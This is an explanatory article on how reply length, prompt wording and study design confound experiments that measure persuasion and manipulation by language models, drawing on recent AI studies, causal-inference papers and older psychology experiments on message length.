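# How response length and wording can distort measurements of persuasion and manipulation by language models

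## What a persuasion experiment measures and where confounds enter

Since 2022, researchers have run experiments to measure how much text from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, changes what people think. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work in politics, public health, shopping, misinformation and charity. It treats persuasion as a deliberate attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction, and includes only studies that recorded how people responded to the text.

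A well-run experiment reliably measures how much each condition influenced people. Explaining the result is harder, because conditions usually differ in several ways at once, including the length and wording of the model's replies.

### The standard experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, follows the usual procedure. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant first rated a policy stance on three 0–100 items, and the mean gave the starting attitude. Software then randomly assigned the participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. The pair exchanged typed messages for two to ten turns, each consisting of one message from the participant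 and one reply. The median persuasive conversation lasted six turns and fourteen minutes. Afterwards, the participant rated the same stance again.

Many experiments replace the conversation with a single finished message, which can give quite different results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 76,977 people in Britain and found that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model.

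The persuasive effect is the difference between the average final rating of the people who met the persuasion and the average final rating of the control group:

$$\text{persuasive effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose 200 people rate a tax on sugary drinks, in two groups of 100 that both start at an average of 50. One group talks to a model that argues for the tax and finishes at 61. The other chats with a model about something unrelated and finishes at 52. The persuasive effect is 9 points, which is the first group's 11-point rise minus the 2 points that ratings rose without any persuasion. People reconsider when asked twice, or guess what the researcher hopes to see. The average also doesn't show how the change was distributed. Everyone could have moved by 9 points, or three people in ten could have moved by 30 while the rest stayed where they were.

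The first rating is still useful because randomly assigned groups rarely start with exactly the same average attitude. Adjusting for each person's starting attitude removes some of that chance variation and makes the estimate more precise.

Most experiments use a between-subjects design, in which each participant receives only one kind of persuasion. In a within-subjects design, each participant receives several kinds. This requires fewer people, but one message can affect the response to the next. The measured outcome can be a behaviour rather than an attitude. In the last of their four studies, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children.

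Most studies take the second rating within minutes, so the figure measures short-term change. When the same team followed up with participants from its three attitude studies five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### What the control group does

A passive control group receives no message. Noels and colleagues describe a propaganda experiment in which about 24% of people who had read nothing agreed with the thesis, compared with 47% of those who had read an article written by human propagandists. The difference reflects everything that came with the article, including the few minutes readers spent thinking about the subject.

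An active control group does something similar to the treatment group, but without the persuasion. In the Oxford and AI Security Institute experiments, which pitted AI against champion debaters, among others, control participants chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. They too spent time typing to a chatbot that responded to them, so doing this can't account for the difference between the groups.

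Some control conditions are themselves persuasive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave the control group a set of flip cards that favoured one side, just as the model did. The comparison therefore measures how much more persuasive a conversation is than one-sided reading, and more convincing cards make the model look less persuasive. On health questions, the cards worked unusually well and the model's measured advantage was smallest. The paper gives the strong baseline as one possible reason.

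A 9-point persuasive effect means something different when the control group received no message than when it read one-sided material, even if both effects are measured on the same scale.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Under the definition that Akbulut and colleagues adopt, manipulation is one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion, another kind, offers facts and reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the listener's judgement, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and Akbulut and colleagues therefore count even a failed attempt as a harm. A harmful outcome occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action in a way that works against their interests.

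Evaluators can measure two quantities, efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how much people change, and measuring it requires human participants and a control group. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, such as playing on guilt or inventing urgency, and evaluators measure it by reading the model's replies. A model might manipulate often and convince nobody, or it might convince many people with honest evidence and so have high efficacy but low propensity.

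An efficacy score doesn't show whether a sound argument or a trick moved a rating from 40 to 70. This is why the Google DeepMind team calls its measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoids the word "manipulative" in the name.

### What randomisation secures

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything that preceded the conversation: age, politics, stubbornness, mood. If they differ afterwards, the condition caused the difference. (Dropout can weaken this. In two of the debater study's experiments somewhat more people left some conditions than others, and the team checked that the AI's lead survived pessimistic assumptions about the leavers.)

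The guarantee covers only the condition as a whole, though. A participant assigned to "model A" gets replies that the model produced under a particular instruction, with a particular length, wording and speed. The experiment measures the combined effect of the model and these features. Confounding enters when someone attributes that effect to only one of them.

A confound is a feature that differs between the compared conditions along with the feature of interest and could itself produce the difference in outcome. In the textbook example, doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, which makes the drug look worse than it is. Randomly assigning patients to groups fixes that problem, but it doesn't remove a confound that is part of the treatment itself. A larger sample doesn't remove it either, and only gives a more precise estimate of the same ambiguous difference.

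Suppose an evaluator tests two models with the same instruction. Model A has a persuasive effect of 12 points and averages 300 words per reply, while model B has an effect of 8 points and averages 150 words. The evaluator can conclude that model A moves people four points more than model B when both are used as they are, but not that model A argues better. Model A might also score 8 if it wrote 150 words, in which case length would account for the whole gap, or it might still score 12. The evaluator can't tell which, because the experiment contains no 150-word replies from model A. Whether leaving length uncontrolled is an error depends on the question, since an evaluator may reasonably want either the total effect of switching models or the direct effect at a fixed length.

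The debater study is a real example of this problem. In its first experiment, the AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, but it also wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the next experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition that limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The unrestricted AI was 4.1 points ahead of debaters who had by then been coached. The restricted AI was level with them (a difference of 0.0, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

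That is good evidence that the lead did not come from better arguments at equal output. It doesn't show which restriction mattered, because the team imposed both together. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. The researchers favour the claims as the explanation, and other evidence in the study supports them, but the restrictions alone can't separate the effect of claims from the effects of word count or speed.

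Differences other than length can also confound a comparison between models. The *Levers* study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested whether bigger models persuade better. The commercial models in its sample differed in size, but also in post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The team therefore gave the same post-training to open models of many sizes. Among these, each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion. Among the commercial models the figure was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Two releases of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.50 points, so inferring the effect of size from a ranking of the commercial models would have given the wrong answer. Even the 1.83-point figure may partly reflect differences in the replies, such as length, because small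 and large models with the same post-training don't necessarily write equally long answers.

Comparisons across studies are more open to confounding, because nobody assigned the conditions at random. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found practically no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations), but the results varied widely, and about three quarters of the variation could not be explained by chance.

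Their table of studies shows why that variation is hard to interpret. All five estimates for models of the GPT-3 family come from single messages of under 200 words, and all three estimates for Claude models come from conversations of several rounds. If the Claude studies had found greater persuasion, the newer model, the format and the extra text would have been equally plausible explanations.

### Length, prompt wording and the choice of variants

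Response length is the amount of text the model produces per message or per conversation, measured in words or in tokens (the word fragments that models process). It tends to change when researchers vary something else. Noels and colleagues report an experiment in which telling models to be more or less persuasive changed the length of their output as well as its persuasiveness. Comparing the two instructions therefore also means comparing texts of different lengths.

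Prompt wording is the exact text of the instructions the model receives, which participants normally never see. In the *Levers* study, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, while a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced 8.34. An evaluator who gave one model the factual instruction and another the basic one could therefore report a gap of about two points even if the models were identical. Hackenburg and colleagues guarded against this by randomly assigning one of eight instructions to each conversation, partly because models can respond differently to small changes in wording.

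When a single message represents a whole category, its effect can be mistaken for the effect of the category. Suppose a team compares emotional with factual appeals by writing one message of each kind, and the factual message, which happens to include a startling statistic, is more persuasive. Even with thousands of participants, the result would apply only to that message. The team would need several text variants, meaning different finished messages of each kind, before it could say much about factual appeals in general. The same applies to prompt variants, the different instructions that could represent one condition.

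Conversations ease the problem somewhat, because the model responds to each participant's remarks and no two people read the same text. Because of this variation, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object to experiments that treat the model as one uniform stimulus. They add that researchers may credit the quality of the arguments for an effect that depends on whether people see the machine as an authority or as a gullible program that believes official sources. This is a fair warning about how to explain an effect, but the measured effect of the whole condition still stands. Even a thousand different conversations can all come from a single instruction, and the results may then not generalize to other instructions.

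### Who relies on the results

AI developers, government institutes and university researchers all run these tests, often together. Google DeepMind published manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro in the model card (the public document that accompanies a release) and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework (the company's policy for severe risks). Akbulut and colleagues present their method as a way to govern the release of new models. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids certain manipulative practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Experiments can only indirectly help determine whether a practice meets that standard, because researchers may not inflict significant harm on participants.

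Attributing a difference in persuasiveness to the wrong cause can lead to a mistake in any of these decisions. If length produces the whole four-point gap between models A and B, a developer who attributes the gap to model A itself might hold back its release when a limit on reply length would have brought it down to model B's level. The opposite mistake seems more worrying. Someone might approve model B because it was less persuasive, and a customer might then instruct it to write twice as much, which could make it more persuasive than it was when tested.

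## Is length a confound, a mechanism or part of the capability?

Whether longer replies invalidate a comparison between two models depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot may only need to know how persuasive it is when it writes as it normally does. A researcher may want to know whether it argues better than another model, and someone designing a safeguard will want to know which features of its replies persuade people. If the chatbot is more persuasive only because its replies are longer, the comparison can still answer the developer's question but mislead the researcher.

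### Total effect, direct effect and mediation

Suppose an evaluator tests two models, A and B, and this time gets replies of 150 and 300 words from each. The table shows invented figures for the replies' persuasive effects, in points.

| Model | Effect at 150 words | Effect at 300 words | Usual reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 12 | 300 words |
| B | 9 | 11.5 | 150 words |

When each model writes at its usual length, model A has an effect of 12 points and model B has an effect of 9. The 3-point gap is the total effect of using A instead of B, including whatever A gains by writing more. Length isn't a confound here, because the evaluator makes no claim about why the gap exists.

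The direct effect at fixed length is the gap within one column of the table. With $Y(m,\ell)$ standing for the persuasive effect of model $m$ when it writes replies of $\ell$ words, the two quantities are:

$$\text{total effect} = Y(A,300) - Y(B,150) = 12 - 9 = 3$$

$$\text{direct effect at 150 words} = Y(A,150) - Y(B,150) = 9.5 - 9 = 0.5$$

The direct effect at 300 words is also 0.5 points. The other 2.5 points come from A's extra 150 words. Using the 3-point gap to measure how much better A's arguments are would overstate A's lead sixfold, so length is a confound for that claim.

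The calculation is simple here because the gap between A and B is the same at both lengths. Suppose B reached only 10 points at 300 words, perhaps because it pads its longer replies. A would then lead by 2 points at 300 words and by 0.5 at 150. Length would account for 1 point of the total gap if the evaluator compared the models at 300 words, and 2.5 points if the evaluator compared them at 150. A direct effect therefore means little unless the evaluator states the length at which it was measured.

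The choice of model affects the length of the replies, and the length affects people's attitudes, so length is a mediator, part of the route by which the model changes minds. This only partly explains the effect, since a 300-word reply might work because it has room for more evidence or because it looks thorough. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, opens with an imaginary study of the second possibility, in which readers take length as a sign that a message has good reasons behind it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more fact-checkable claims had larger effects, but they leave a similar question open. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might be impressed by the number of claims.

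O'Keefe recommends distinguishing features of a text from people's reactions to it. A researcher who compares a long message with a short one can confirm the difference by counting words, whether or not participants say the long one seemed long. Their answers are useful only as a measure of a reaction that might explain the effect. Even then, randomly assigning people to long and short messages can show that length matters but not which reaction was responsible, because the reactions weren't randomly assigned.

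Researchers in this area use causal terms loosely. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) call length both a confounder and an "undesirable mediator". They study AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They ask how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's, which is a direct effect at fixed length. In strict causal terms, a confounder influences both which condition someone gets and how they respond. Length follows from the condition, so it is a confound only in the looser sense of a rival explanation.

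### Effect per word

Dividing the effect by the number of words looks like an easy way to allow for length. At the models' usual lengths, it reverses the ranking:

$$A: \frac{12}{300} = 0.04 \text{ points per word} \qquad B: \frac{9}{150} = 0.06 \text{ points per word}$$

Yet A is more persuasive than B at both 150 and 300 words. The ratio is misleading because the effect doesn't grow in proportion to length. A's first 150 words produce 9.5 points and its next 150 add only 2.5, so its average falls from 0.063 points per word to 0.04. That drop is larger than the difference between A and B, so ranking models by effect per word mostly ranks them by brevity.

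When model B's replies are doubled to 300 words, its effect in the table is 11.5 points. It would be 18 if the effect per word stayed at 0.06 points. The ratio is a fair summary only if the effect starts at zero and rises in a straight line, which seems unlikely for persuasion. In their correction for length, Dubois and colleagues put the difference in length through a function that flattens out (the hyperbolic tangent), because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. That was a reasonable guess about an AI judge's preferences, but they didn't measure how people respond to persuasion.

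It's also unclear which words to count. If a participant reads six replies from model A, totaling 1,800 words, the ratio is 0.04 when we divide by the average length of a reply but less than 0.007 when we divide by the total.

Length is sometimes limited in practice. A campaign may pay for every text message it sends, or readers may stop reading after a paragraph. The evaluator can then compare what each model achieves within the limit. With a limit of 150 words, A wins by 9.5 points to 9.

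### The case against fixing length

A serious objection to comparing systems at equal length is that it removes part of what makes a language model persuasive, and so understates how persuasive the model is. A model can write 300 relevant words in under a second, which a person can't, and a campaign using it would have no reason to hold it to 50. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over coached debaters disappeared.

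Research on benchmarks gives some support to the objection. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared human judgements with AlpacaEval scores for several sets of GPT-4 answers. People preferred a set of concise answers to the baseline's answers only 10.8% of the time. The AI judge's uncorrected figure was 16.0%, but the length-corrected figure was 35.2%. For a set labelled "quality enhancement", people's figure was 66.7%, the uncorrected score was 70.2% and the corrected score 49.4%. In both cases the correction moved the score away from what people thought. Some of what it removed was probably information that readers wanted, since the paper's own explanation of length bias is that longer answers carry more "information mass". (The same paper includes a case in which the judge chose a redundant answer to a simple question, so some of the extra length was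 certainly worthless.)

The objection is right about risk. To estimate how much harm a system could do, an evaluator needs to measure its total effect at whatever length a malicious user would choose, so a low score on 50-word responses would be falsely reassuring.

Comparing systems without controlling for response length doesn't justify claims about why one is more persuasive than another. Suppose a developer trains a model to be less manipulative, and its persuasive effect falls by 3 points. If the training merely made the replies shorter, a customer could undo most of the improvement by asking for longer ones. The developer can find this out only by comparing the old and new versions at the same length. A comparison in which one model wrote twice as much as the other also does little to predict how persuasive each would be in short text messages.

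Length is also easy to change, so "as deployed" is a less definite standard than it sounds. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible. Asking for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that a version of GPT-4 scored without that request. The researchers point out that a benchmark compares models together with their instructions, though people usually think it compares the models alone. These results reflect an AI judge's preferences, and the effects on persuasion may differ in size. In the invented example, a customer who tells B to write 300 words gets an effect of 11.5 points, which shrinks A's lead to half a point. The total effect of 3 points applies only when nobody gives that instruction.

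The AI's advantage from writing quickly also depends partly on the chat interface. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that no one could paste in AI-written text, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the human persuaders. If pasting were allowed, a professional with a library of prepared paragraphs could send long messages quickly, though the AI would probably keep some of its advantage.

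### Why adding word count to a regression is not a safe remedy

If an evaluator has only conversations of natural length, adding each conversation's word count to the regression may not recover the direct effect. Evaluators ordinarily adjust for people's starting attitudes, which exist before the software assigns a condition. The length of the replies is determined after assignment, partly by the participant. Someone who keeps raising objections gives the model more to answer and may also be harder to persuade.

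An extreme example shows the damage. Models A and B are equally persuasive, and length has no effect on persuasion. Each model talks to 50 open-minded people, who move 10 points, and 50 resistant people, who move 4, so both models have an average effect of 7. Both write long replies to all the resistant people, who argue back. B writes short replies to all the open-minded people, while A is wordier and writes long replies to half of them.

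An evaluator now compares only the conversations with long replies. B gave long replies to the 50 resistant people, whose average is 4. A gave them to 50 resistant and 25 open-minded people, whose average is 6. A therefore appears to be 2 points more persuasive at equal length. Both models average 10 in the conversations with short replies. A regression that includes an indicator for long replies blends these two comparisons. It estimates A's advantage at about 1.3 points and the effect of long replies at about −5 points, although length had no effect.

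This is post-treatment bias, the subject of Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. They derive a formula for it in a simple linear model. Adapted to a comparison between conversations of the same length, it becomes:

$$\text{estimated gap} = \text{true gap} + \gamma \left( E[u \mid A,\ell] - E[u \mid B,\ell] \right)$$

Here $u$ is another participant characteristic, such as open-mindedness, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it affects the outcome. The expressions in brackets are the averages of $u$ among people who received replies of length $\ell$ from each model. Random assignment makes the average of $u$ equal, apart from chance, between everyone who talked to A and everyone who talked to B, but it doesn't do so among only those who received long replies. In the example, $\gamma$ is 6 points, a third of A's long-reply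 group is open-minded and none of B's is. The bias is therefore 6 × 1/3, or 2 points, which is the entire apparent gap.

The bias can be any size and go in either direction, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Montgomery and colleagues describe a civics class that makes students more likely to vote. A researcher controls for students' interest in politics, measured after the class. Students who are still uninterested after taking the class are an unusually disengaged group, while the uninterested students who never took it are more mixed. Comparing these two groups could make the class look as if it discouraged voting.

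Experienced researchers often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. In 35 of them, the analysis conditioned on something the treatment could have affected, and nine conditioned on a variable that the article itself showed the treatment had affected. Discarding cases can do the same harm as adding a variable to the regression, so an evaluator who keeps only the conversations with 200 to 300 words per reply makes the same mistake even if the regression doesn't include word count.

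If the evaluator in the example had measured open-mindedness before the conversations and adjusted for it, the bias would have disappeared. Real people's resistance is harder to capture in a few questions. Asking those questions beforehand may also prime people to react differently to the treatment, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*.

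Experiments with single messages avoid part of the problem, because the text is written before anyone reads it and a stubborn reader can't make it longer. The longer messages may still differ from the shorter ones in other ways, such as topic or the strength of the available evidence. A developer could create such a difference deliberately by cutting short the answers to questions that its model handles badly. The regression that Dubois and colleagues used to correct for length would then attribute the bad results to shortness and raise the model's corrected score. To prevent this, they added a mild penalty on the length term, so that the regression would attribute poor performance to the model first.

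The same difficulty affects attempts to show what mediates an effect. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a regression that included the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation (on a logarithmic scale) and whether the persuader was an AI or a human. With claims included, the difference between AI and humans was small and not clearly distinguishable from zero, at −0.9 points in one version and +1.4 in another. They say, with suitable caution, that this is consistent with the claims accounting for much of the AI's advantage. But the claims were made after participants were assigned to conditions, and a participant who asks for evidence may both prompt more claims and be more willing to change their mind. The regression is best read alongside the experiment in which the researchers themselves restricted the AI's output.

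### Why features of a text are hard to vary alone

If the evaluator instead tells each model in advance to write 150 words, resistant participants can no longer determine which conversations are compared. But to write 150 words instead of 300, a model has to leave out examples, qualifications, courtesies or whole arguments, and any of these omissions could affect the result.

Statisticians study this as "text as a treatment". *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the property a writer intends from the property a reader perceives. When a customer tries to write a polite complaint, other properties, such as its topic, brevity and sentiment, vary along with the politeness. The clerk who reads it forms an impression of all of these properties and decides how quickly to respond. The effect of telling people to write politely equals the effect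 of readers perceiving politeness only under certain assumptions, one of which is that readers perceive what the writer intended. An instruction to be concise raises the same issue, because a reader may find the model's response focused or curt.

Pryzant and colleagues worked with texts that weren't randomly assigned, but random assignment doesn't remove the problem. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which 1,886 voters rated randomly assigned biographies of political candidates from 0 to 100. The 1,246 biographies came from Wikipedia. Those that mentioned military service tended to score well, but they also differed from the others in education, family background, length and level of detail, so the higher ratings don't show that voters were responding to the service itself.

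Having a language model write the biographies doesn't automatically solve this. As Imai and Nakamura explain, the model has learned which words go together in real texts, so a request for a military career may change other features too. They require what they call separability, which means that a researcher can change the feature of interest without thereby changing the other features that affect the outcome. To check this, a researcher can start by trying to imagine two biographies that differ only in military service.

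Length can be varied independently of some features of a reply but not others. A model can probably be equally warm in 150 words and in 300, but it can't fit twenty checkable claims into fifty words. An evaluator could give the short and long replies the same ten claims, but the comparison would then measure the effect of padding, which isn't what most people mean by the effect of length. If longer replies are more persuasive because they contain more claims, holding the claims constant removes the effect that the evaluator set out to measure.

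Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, distinguish content, which should stay the same, from style, which a writer is free to change. Their running example is a university instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. The instructor can't turn a statistics course into a chemistry course, but can make the description more concrete or less formal. They count being terse or detailed as style. This is sensible for a course catalogue, where the subject and prerequisites are fixed, but it suits persuasion less well, because the details often make up the argument. Removing the statistics from a case for a sugar tax, for example, changes the argument itself.

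### Overlap, and representations that contain the treatment

Statistical adjustment of any kind needs comparable cases in both conditions. For a treatment $T$ (1 or 0) and other features $Z$, the requirement, known as overlap or positivity, is:

$$0 < P(T=1 \mid Z=z) < 1$$

Overlap requires every relevant combination of other features to be possible in both conditions. It is violated if A's replies always have between 280 and 320 words and B's always have between 130 and 170. There are then no replies of equal length to compare, and a regression must extrapolate. Suppose A has an effect of 12 points at about 300 words and B has 9 at about 150. The data don't determine how much of A's effect comes from the extra 150 words. If they add nothing, A leads by 3 points at equal length. If they add 2.5 points, A leads by 0.5, and if they add 4, B leads by 1.

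*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, which doesn't check whether the model's response lengths overlap with the baseline's. If a model always writes more than the baseline, nobody can accurately estimate how good its answers would be at the baseline's length, but the formula still produces a number.

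With whole texts, overlap fails almost completely because exact wordings hardly ever recur. Wibisono and Wang instead score how strongly each text displays a feature, keep the scores away from 0 and 1, and estimate what would happen if the mix of texts shifted towards higher or lower scores. An evaluator applying this method to length would ask how persuasion would change if replies became somewhat shorter within the range that the model already produces. This question is more modest than asking what would happen at exactly 150 words, but the evaluator can answer it from the evidence.

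The method of adjustment can also cause overlap to fail. Nobody can list every feature of a text that might matter, so analysts often use a language model or a topic model to convert each text into a set of numbers, known as a representation. They then compare texts with similar numbers. A richer representation captures more of the features that need adjusting for, but it may also capture the treatment.

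*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) uses product reviews as an example. An analyst wants to know whether positive reviews increase sales, and needs to adjust for the type of product because books and films sell at different rates. Words such as "loved" and "hated" define the treatment, and a representation of the full review includes them, so it separates positive from negative reviews almost perfectly. The analyst looks for a negative review with the same representation as a positive one and finds none, even though there are many positive and negative reviews of similar books.

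They also prove a limit on how much overlap can survive. The propensity score $e$ is the probability that a text with a given representation belongs to the treated group. If $R$ is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve in guessing the treatment from the representation, then for any margin $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5:

$$P(\alpha \le e \le 1-\alpha) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

If a classifier can predict the treatment from the text with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of texts can have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The rest have few similar texts in the other group.

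In 1,000 simulations with a true effect of 0.5, Neubrander and colleagues found that a topic model of the full text gave 99.98% of documents scores outside that range. Weighting the documents by those scores left a bias of 0.090, only slightly below the 0.110 with no adjustment. When they fitted the topic model after deleting the words that defined the treatment, the proportion of extreme scores fell to 1.7% and the bias to 0.009. Erasing everything in the representation that linearly predicted the treatment left the bias at 0.110, because a real confounder also predicts the treatment and so was erased too.

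Imai and Nakamura face the same difficulty with the internal numbers from which a language model generates its text. When the model always produces the same text from the same numbers, those numbers completely determine whether the biography mentions military service, so adjusting for them directly leaves no overlap. Their method learns a smaller summary of the numbers that helps predict voters' ratings, without training it to predict the treatment. They then use this summary to estimate propensity scores. Scores close to 0 or 1 are a sign that separability may have failed.

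Neither approach transfers easily to length. Deleting words works when a known vocabulary defines the treatment, as with "loved" and "hated", but every word contributes to a word count. Neubrander and colleagues note that deletion also hides the original document's length, which may need adjusting for. For language models, they replace the words with a neutral placeholder, which preserves the length but loses the mathematical guarantee.

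A comparison between two models can have the same problem. If model A has a recognisable style, a detailed representation of the text will reveal which model wrote each reply, and almost every reply will have a propensity score near 0 or 1. Adjusting for the text then can't show how B would have done with A's arguments, or A with B's word count. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting the models to write longer or shorter answers when the existing ones don't overlap, to provide the missing comparisons.

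## What experiments show about length and persuasion

Decades before language models could write persuasive messages, psychologists were testing whether longer messages are more persuasive. Their experiments were small and used printed texts, but some separate the number of arguments from the number of words more cleanly than recent work does. Experiments with language models are far larger and more relevant to evaluators, but they usually change several things at once.

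### When more arguments persuade

Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave students a text with either three or nine arguments. They varied whether the arguments were strong or weak and whether the issue mattered personally to the reader. Students with little at stake agreed more after reading nine arguments than after reading three. For students with something at stake, the effect of extra arguments depended on the quality of the arguments.

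The usual explanation is that people who don't care enough to examine a list of arguments, or aren't able to judge them, can still see that the list is long and may assume that a case with so many arguments is probably right. People who do examine the arguments respond to their content.

Other experiments fit this account less well. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Some expected to discuss the topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, and six arguments changed their opinions more than two did. The other students were influenced by the communicator's likability but not by the number of arguments. This is some evidence against the idea that a long list impresses people who aren't paying attention, although these students may have relied on likability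 because it was easier to judge.

*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* also compared nine arguments with three. To make the issue matter to some of the students, the researchers let them vote on the questions in their own final examination. Neither the number of arguments nor the students' involvement had a significant main effect on any outcome. The arguments were of moderate quality, so perhaps they were neither strong enough to persuade careful readers nor weak enough to put them off. The 1984 pattern is plausible, but an evaluator can't take it for granted.

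Nine arguments also normally take more words than three, so the number of arguments and the length of the text usually change together. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, kept the arguments the same and varied how many words they took. In a first session, 120 psychology students had two minutes to list what they knew about preserving the environment and two more to list what they had done to preserve it. One or two weeks later, they read an interview with a biology student who was not strongly in favour of preservation.

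The biology student gave three strong or three weak arguments. The strong ones cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and the weak ones cited people such as a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. The long versions averaged about 160 words and the short versions 71 to 83, but both contained essentially the same information. In a pretest, students had rated the long and short versions as similarly strong.

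The table shows the students' final opinions on a 15-point scale, adjusted for their initial opinions and averaged here over the strong and weak arguments. Higher numbers mean closer agreement with the speaker's position.

| Facts and experiences listed beforehand | Long version | Short version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| More than 6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

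Roughly doubling the number of words raised scores by 1.5 points, about a tenth of the scale, among students who could list little about the subject. It made almost no difference among the other students. Because the experiment tested padding almost in isolation, the result suggests that padding persuades people who know little about the subject.

The evidence that length persuades only the least informed students is weaker. Length had a statistically significant effect in that group and not in the other two, but this doesn't establish that the groups differ. The interaction between length and prior knowledge, which tests that difference directly, was not significant. With 8 to 14 students in each combination of conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of length among the better informed.

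It's also unclear from the students' questionnaire answers why the long versions were persuasive. Wood and colleagues expected uninformed readers to use the rule of thumb that long messages are strong. But students did not rate the long arguments as more valid. They rated the speaker as somewhat more expert when he spoke at length, but in the averages this difference appears mainly among the best-informed students, whose opinions length hardly affected. The least-informed students, whom the long versions did persuade, rated his expertise almost the same for long and short versions.

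If knowledge does protect people against being persuaded by length alone, the measured persuasiveness of a wordy model will depend on who takes part in the evaluation. Hackenburg and colleagues found a loosely similar pattern in the debater study, where the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 among people who knew more. But the AI's replies differed from the humans' in much more than length.

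### An AI held to human length and speed

The debater study comes closest to a direct test with a language model. It compared unrestricted AI models with models held to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The restricted models had a target of 51 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds before each reply, based on how the debaters had written in the first experiment. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the team adjusted it daily to bring the average closer to the target. Before the second experiment, the 43 returning debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

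The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The restrictions reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), which eliminated that lead. The interval around the resulting tie, from −1.7 to +1.6, is consistent with a small lead for either side, but not with a 4.1-point lead.

Restricted and unrestricted conversations lasted about the same number of turns (6.4 and 6.5), so people quitting sooner does not explain why the AI was less persuasive when restricted. Over a whole conversation, participants read about 330 words from the restricted AI and about 1,900 from the unrestricted AI, assuming the latter wrote 294 words per message, as it had in the first experiment.

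The coached debaters wrote about 290 words per conversation. Their messages averaged roughly 61 words, more than the restricted AI's target, because the team had based that target on measurements it took before coaching made the debaters wordier. But their conversations lasted only 4.7 turns, so the two mismatches almost exactly cancel in the total. An evaluator who copies the design shouldn't count on that, and would do well to record words per conversation as well as words per message.

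Because the team imposed both restrictions together, the loss of 4.2 points is the sum of two unknown effects. With $Y$ as the AI's persuasive effect at a given length and speed:

$$\underbrace{Y(\text{long, fast}) - Y(\text{short, slow})}_{4.2} = \underbrace{\left[Y(\text{long, fast}) - Y(\text{short, fast})\right]}_{\text{effect of length}} + \underbrace{\left[Y(\text{short, fast}) - Y(\text{short, slow})\right]}_{\text{effect of speed}}$$

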